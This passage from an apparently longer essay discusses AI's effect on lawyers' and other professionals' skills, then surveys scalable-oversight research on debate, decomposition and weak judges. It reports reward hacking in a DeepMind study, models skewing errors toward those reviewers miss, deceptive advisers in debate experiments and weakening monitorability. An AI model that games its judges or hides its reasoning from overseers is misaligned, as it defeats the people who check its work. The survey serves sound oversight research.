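Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, all law professors at the University of Minnesota, ran a randomised trial in autumn 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year students. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says they expected early AI use to leave students with a poorer understanding of the law. The trial had four tasks, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes in detail.

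| Task | Time | Who could use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources | Up to 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem, with the first memo to hand | Up to 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

Students who had AI for the first task wrote summaries that were 50 to 70 percent better than those of students without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better when they later had to apply the rule and nobody had AI. Schwarcz thinks AI had helped them understand the law. He points out that their later advantage disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the summaries.

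Better notes could also explain this pattern. The students kept their first memos for the third task, so half of them worked from notes that AI had helped to write. They could have applied the rule more successfully without understanding it any better. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because the students answered them without notes. The researchers found no loss of comprehension on those questions. The results are good evidence against immediate harm, but weaker evidence that AI made anyone a better lawyer.

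A reader commenting on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for the unaided students to absorb the sources. The comparison is still useful because lawyers often work in a hurry. But it compares AI use with rushed reading, and a trainee with a week to study the same sources might learn more without AI.

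The students also used AI with unusual care. They had instructions to read the sources, check the summary against them and ask follow-up questions, and they had completed at least a year of law school. Schwarcz says that a different design might have produced the harm he expected, and that nobody yet has data on how AI affects lawyers' skills in the long term.

The benefit probably depends on the model too. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Students can carry a misreading into their later work as easily as a good summary.

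The warnings from the other professions are plausible, but they rest on argument and experience rather than tests of anyone's skill. Pope Leo compared the brain to a muscle, 84000 expressed fears for future translators, and Heppler described his own reading. A useful study would have half of a group of trainee translators correct machine translations for a term while the others translated from scratch. Both groups would then work without AI to find misreadings planted in a machine's draft. Historians could run the same test with transcriptions, and seminaries with summaries of biblical passages.

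### Did earlier tools do the same?

People have worried about labour-saving tools before. In Theodramatist's *On AI and Ministry*, the Episcopal priest Chris Corbin recalls that many writers in the 1980s hid their use of word processors so nobody would think the machine was doing the work for them. Gore Vidal said in 1984 that word processing was "erasing" literature.

Some tools did make skills less necessary, and people who gave up those skills gained time for work that mattered more. A concordance lists the verses in which a word appears, so a preacher can use one to find related passages without knowing much of the Bible by heart. Legal databases spare lawyers hours with printed indexes. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let accountants move from calculation to bookkeeping and tax strategy.

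But people can check these tools without the skill that the tools replaced. A preacher can check a concordance by opening the Bible at the verse, without having memorized it. To check a model's reading of the lending clause, however, a lawyer has to work out what the clause covers, which is the task the lawyer gave the model. Likewise, only someone who can read old handwriting can tell whether a model has transcribed it correctly.

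A checker doesn't need the whole skill, though. Someone who couldn't have drafted the brief may still see, after reading the deed, that the clause is about lending books. Senior lawyers spend much of their time judging other people's drafts. They learned this partly by writing their own, but trainees might also learn it by correcting flawed drafts under supervision. The programmers who studied AI-written code and then did well on the quiz are slight evidence for this.

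That kind of training would help least with ambiguity collapse, because the lawyer has to think of the missing interpretation, much as they would when writing the brief themselves.

AI can also be a good teacher. *Epistemic Transfer* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used unrestricted AI later did worse at mathematics without it, while an AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. A law student could likewise interpret the deed first and then ask a model for the strongest objection, which would provide practice and correction that asking for the answer would not.

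### What each remedy protects

The remedies protect different people, so a profession will probably need more than one.

| Remedy | Do experts keep the skill? | Do novices acquire it? | Does it reveal dependence on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first draft oneself | Probably, if they also read the text before asking a model | Partly, since they still need correction | No |
| AI-free training | Not after the training ends | Yes, if somebody corrects their work | Only with an AI-free exam |
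| Allowing experts uses denied to novices | No | Yes, while the restriction lasts | No |
| Regular unaided work for experts | Probably | No | Yes, if somebody assesses it |

Carey Nieuwhof advises pastors to write the first draft themselves. This keeps up the habit of forming an interpretation, but revising with AI can still make the draft worse. In the last task of the Minnesota trial, students revised their memos with AI, and weaker memos tended to improve while some of the best got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their arguments less precise. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because unusually high marks tend to fall the second time and unusually low ones tend to rise. The size of that effect is unknown because every student had AI for this task, which left no unaided group for comparison.

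Training without AI is the most direct way to protect novices' skills. Schwarcz bans AI for first-year law students and gives them closed-book exams. Corbin would ban all use of generative AI by students while they are learning, because it prevents them from developing the abilities they would need to check its research. Such bans are consistent with the experiments, but none of the experiments shows how long a ban should last.

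A ban on AI in training also needs a test at the end, because a teacher may not be able to tell from coursework who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied competitive programmers whose practice records looked as if they had used AI. The same record could come from using AI to learn faster or to avoid practising. Among programmers who had qualified for a major contest, those who had shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to do better when AI was prohibited. Yao attributes this to the qualifying stage, which had already excluded people who let AI replace their practice. An unaided exam could screen trainee lawyers or translators in the same way, without banning AI from their studies.

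Corbin and Schwarcz would both let experts do more with AI than novices. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to be at less risk because their skills are already "baked in", but says he has no data to test this. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so if their decline was real, long experience didn't prevent it. Experienced people can also be novices at a particular task. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, but they were beginners with the new library. A tax lawyer reading a charitable deed for the first time is in a similar position, so permission to use AI should depend on knowledge of the task as well as seniority.

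For experts, the most promising remedy may be regular work without AI. The Decoder reports that experts responding to the Polish study called for this, along with training and performance monitoring. It need not take much extra time. In the earlier example, a brief took 20 hours by hand and nine hours and 40 minutes with AI. A lawyer who wrote one brief in ten by hand would spend about 11 percent more time overall than one who used AI for all ten. It is unknown whether one brief in ten is enough practice.

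Monitoring would be harder in law than in medicine. Even the Polish study had too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably, and a lawyer might write only a few unaided briefs a year. A firm could learn more by occasionally asking its lawyers to find the problems, without AI, in a draft with several planted misreadings and a missing interpretation.

Employers may not want to pay for their staff to practise without AI. Schwarcz says, admittedly a little cynically, that many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. A firm that trains its juniors slowly also risks losing them to a competitor that didn't pay for the training. Professional bodies are better placed to require unaided practice, because they can impose the cost on every firm at once.

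## What do these rules show about overseeing AI reasoning at scale?

The four professions' rules make a named person answer for AI-assisted work, but they do little to help that person find a misreading. Research on scalable oversight is about how to provide that help. Two of its methods, debate between models and breaking a task into parts, resemble things that lawyers, pastors and historians already do. Both have helped in experiments, though the results depend heavily on who judges and what the judge can see.

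### When the judge is weaker than the model

In this research, a judge is any person or model that decides whether an answer is good. During training, the judge scores a model's answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model is in use, the judge decides which answers to accept.

A weak judge makes mistakes in both jobs. Random mistakes do limited harm, but training can exploit mistakes that follow a pattern. If a judge tends to approve of confident answers with many citations, the model learns to write such answers whether or not they are right, which researchers call reward hacking.

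*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and had a weaker Gemini model do all the scoring. The scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training, and nobody has such a key for sermons or legal briefs.

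A little arithmetic shows why a better model may not solve the problem. Let *g* be the share of a model's answers that are good, *a* the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of bad answers that the judge accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are bad = (1 − *g*)*b* ÷ [*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*]

Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are good, and the judge accepts 95 percent of those and 20 percent of the bad ones. About 2.3 percent of the accepted answers are then bad. Now suppose further training halves the number of bad answers, but the remaining ones are convincing enough that the judge accepts 80 percent of them. The bad share of accepted answers rises to 4.2 percent.

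In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, expect something similar in AI-written research. They think that training a model to win human approval skews its errors toward those reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Debate and decomposition

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers. Each writes an opening argument, then they reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge is ready to decide. The judge then picks an answer, and in training the winner gets the reward.

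Suppose a judge who hasn't read the library deed has to decide whether the reading room must be free. One model quotes "No fee shall be taken", and the other quotes the surrounding sentences, which are all about lending books. The judge can then see the misreading without reading the whole deed. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which is the central assumption behind debate.

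The other method, decomposition, splits a question too large to check into smaller ones that a person can check, then combines the answers. For the deed, the smaller questions might be which clauses mention fees, what each part covers, and whether anything else governs the reading room. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the method to whole books, dividing each one in a fixed way and training the model on the smallest pieces first.

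Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version in which people do only the parts where the model's confidence is low. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. People answered the subtasks that scored below 0.8, and the model combined the results into a final answer. This raised accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions by 25 percentage points, but the test used at most about 30 questions, chosen because the model's confidence on them was low.

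### Judges who could not read the story

The experiments closest to interpretation asked people about short science-fiction stories they had not read. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its undergraduate debate team. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not. Software marked exact quotations from the story so the judge could trust that they were accurate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

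The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar experiment with AI debaters, again with verified quotations. Both people and models served as judges.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Correct after a debate | Correct after a single adviser | Correct with no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested; guessing gives 50% |
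| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested; guessing gives 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In 2023, GPT-4 argued too poorly for debate to make a difference. It often repeated quotations it had already used and failed to convince judges when it defended a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments at each turn. As the arguments became more persuasive, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges with a single adviser became less accurate. This is encouraging for anyone worried about fluent AI writing, but only if an equally fluent opponent argues the other side.

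The human debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of a story on average, so a judge can sometimes settle a question about a long text from a few well-chosen passages. A client who can't read the source language would need to do the same. But the single adviser used for comparison was wrong half the time, which is less reliable than most current models, so debate's ten-point advantage may not carry over to ordinary use.

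### Results with stronger models

More recent results are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic puzzles, pairing each stronger model with a weaker judge. The models argued for answers they had actually given, and the judge saw the whole problem. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

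The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two failures, judges checked much less themselves once the critic had objected, and accepted the objection on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a busy court could make the same mistake with opposing counsel's objections. The experiment also suggests that the process can be shortened, since a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

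*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing the arguing. People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, a statistically significant rise, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But guessing would give 50 percent, so the debate group ended only slightly better than chance. It also had more room to improve because it started below chance.

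Models did worse as judges, which matters because people can't judge every debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly.

People's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percent among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 percent among sceptics, who needed the correction more.

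*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) casts doubt on debate's central assumption. When a model argued with people who were unsure of the answer, it was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. True claims were more persuasive only when people were already confident they were true. But nobody argued the other side, so the finding is most directly evidence against relying on a single adviser.

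Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking by training the model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent when solutions were scored against the answer key. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic too little room for some explanations.

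The weakest judges may do better when advisers collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that these judges did 6.3 percent better on average when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

### Where professional practice resembles these methods

Citing sources is a form of decomposition. A brief with 40 citations divides one large claim into 40 smaller ones that someone can check individually. But the argument can still be wrong even if every citation passes. A lawyer can confirm that the library deed exists and that "No fee shall be taken" is an exact quotation and still miss the misreading, because neither check involves working out what the clause covers.

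Xu and colleagues met a similar problem when people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. Having a model divide the task into subtasks did not improve results on any of their three sets of deception questions. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the subtasks brought out what a conversation was about instead of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A citation check misses an omitted case in much the same way, since no citation leads to it.

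Combining the answers is also difficult. Forty cases that all follow one earlier decision add little support beyond that decision, but they may impress a reader who counts citations. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped invent debate, argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

Most of the pastors in Barna's survey wanted AI to show rival readings of disputed passages, which resembles debate. A model that lists three interpretations of "This is my body" keeps a pastor who knew only one from missing the others. But listing interpretations doesn't require the model to criticize any of them, so it may present a weak reading as respectfully as a strong one. One of Xu and colleagues' tests shows the difficulty. They gave people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy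 rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

Debate also ends with a winner, which suits a court better than a Bible study. A pastor may want the congregation to know that Christians disagree about a verse, and picking the most persuasive reading would defeat that purpose.

Certification resembles neither method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways a false claim can get past a person checking it. The check may be too weak to expose the error, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. The threat of a fine can make a lawyer open every case and read more carefully, but it doesn't strengthen the check itself. It may also persuade a lawyer not to use a model for an unfamiliar subject.

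The same paper compares a judge who has a single adviser to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A lawyer reviewing a model's brief is in that position until the other side replies. But the lawyer can read the sources, which is a great advantage over the judges in the story experiments.

### What exact quotations leave undetected

Court rules mostly catch fabricated cases and false quotations. If models keep producing fewer of these, the rules will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

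The story experiments give some idea of which problems would remain under a rule against fabrication, because software had already dealt with false quotations. Judges knew which quotations were exact, and every verified quotation could have passed Florida's test for accuracy. Human advisers defending a wrong answer still deceived judges 40 percent of the time. In just over half of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence.

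That 40 percent shows how much damage selection can do even when nothing is invented. It is not an estimate for legal briefs, because the advisers were trying to deceive people who couldn't look at the source.

### When there is no agreed answer

All the accuracy figures for these experiments depend on an answer key. Both story experiments used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. Even then, the debaters considered about 10 percent of the questions completely ambiguous. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges in such cases were guessing what the question's author had in mind.

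The experiments therefore left out most of the cases that make interpretation hard. If "resident" has two defensible meanings, no answer key can show whether an overseer was right to accept one of them. Using a court's ruling as the key would measure how well the overseer predicts courts. That is useful to a lawyer, but it doesn't show that the losing interpretation was wrong.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares human judges with GPT-4o on problems about which state's law governs a dispute. Some states settle this with firm rules and others with open-ended standards. Departures from the expected answer, especially GPT-4o's, were more common under the standards. Some departures avoided a legal cap, and the paper suggests that these may have been principled judgments. Penalising every departure in training would teach a model to apply the law mechanically, perhaps without anyone having chosen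 that approach.

Asking more AI judges doesn't settle whether a verdict is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models matched that model's answer. The models may share the same errors, or the answer key may be wrong, and someone has to read the cases to find out.

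Debate can't supply the missing standard either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions with a model as judge, and found that the judge's prior beliefs significantly affected the verdict. A churchgoer hearing two models debate the Last Supper might likewise side with the one that agrees with their own church.

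Researchers could instead score whether an overseer notices that a defensible reading is missing. Sunni law would suit this test because the four schools' rulings are on record. The test would be much harder to run on a deed that nobody has litigated.

### Sound reasons may not be the model's reasons

A lawyer can check every reason in a brief without learning why the model reached its conclusion. If the librarian's question made it obvious that the library wanted to charge the student, the model might favour the library for that reason and then write a respectable argument about permanent homes. How the model arrived at the argument wouldn't affect whether it was sound, and courts don't ask what a lawyer privately believed.

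It matters much more to someone deciding how far to trust the model with the next thousand questions. A model whose answers favor whoever is asking will sometimes defend a bad position, possibly in a case that nobody checks closely. The librarian could test for this by asking the question again as the student, but couldn't detect it by reading the first answer more carefully.

Debate has the same limitation. The models in Khan and colleagues' experiment could reason in a private scratchpad that the judge never saw, so the judge learned which argument held up under rebuttal but not how either model had arrived at its argument. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems through their actions and written reasoning are weakening.

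### Could appeal, peer review and adversaries keep up?

No judge has read every brief filed in a country, and no historian has read every source behind a national history. People in law and scholarship have managed this for centuries by challenging and correcting one another's work. On this view, AI makes a familiar problem larger, and the answer is to strengthen institutions that already work.

This view has some historical support. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, and that experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. They add that such correction works less well in fields where claims are hard to test, such as psychology. Interpretations are also hard to test, since no experiment will show what the merchant meant by "resident".

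If models write a thousand times as many briefs, an appeals court still can't hear a thousand times as many cases, but one ruling can correct every later case on the same point. That could work especially well for models, because thousands of copies may share a misreading and a developer can retrain them all at once. Appeals still depend on someone who knows they have lost and can afford to object. The student who has to pay might appeal, but a congregation that hears a one-sided sermon doesn't know what was left out.

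Peer review is harder to expand, because a reviewer has to read the work and the number of qualified reviewers grows slowly. AI reviewers are plentiful, but Carro and colleagues found that enlarging a panel of model judges from three to seven didn't make it significantly more accurate. Using different models helped more. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in seven-member panels of different models, but didn't help panels made up of copies of one model.

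Human judges did best when their independent votes were combined and weighted by each person's confidence. Accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. A journal therefore seems right to collect separate reports from its reviewers, though each report still takes someone's time.

Review by an adversary has the best chance of keeping pace with AI, because the adversary can use AI too. Suppose a model interprets 10,000 deeds and gets 200 of them wrong. A critic model objects to 70 percent of the wrong readings and 5 percent of the sound ones, so people have 630 disputes to settle and can ignore about 94 percent of the output. If they settle 84 percent of the disputes correctly, the rate in the human debates about stories, they will accept about 22 of the wrong readings the critic challenged. The critic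 will have missed another 60, leaving 82 errors instead of 200. People will also reject about 78 sound readings.

The 60 unchallenged errors are the most worrying, since both models probably make them. A critic model from another developer, or one told to always argue for a different reading, might find some of them. The people settling the disputes also need the skill to judge them, which they may lose if they never interpret a deed themselves.

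Lawyers know the faults of adversarial systems well. Michael and colleagues list several, including trials decided by one side's greater skill or money, and proceedings so slow and expensive that people settle against their own interests. Using the same model on both sides would remove the difference in skill, and models can produce long arguments cheaply. But someone still has to decide who won, and real opponents may not have equally good models.

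Outside the courts, somebody would have to set up an opposing side. A translation agency could have one model criticize another's draft before the reviser sees it, and a pastor could do the same with a sermon outline. One critique seems to give most of the benefit, so this needn't take much extra work. The reviser or pastor would still have to check every objection against the source, even those that sound right.

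Appeal, peer review and most adversarial challenges also correct mistakes only after they have been made. That is tolerable when a library can refund a fee or a publisher can issue a better translation. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI-written research on whether the next AI system is safe to release. If that research is wrong, people may not discover the mistake until the system is in use, when it could be too late to correct.
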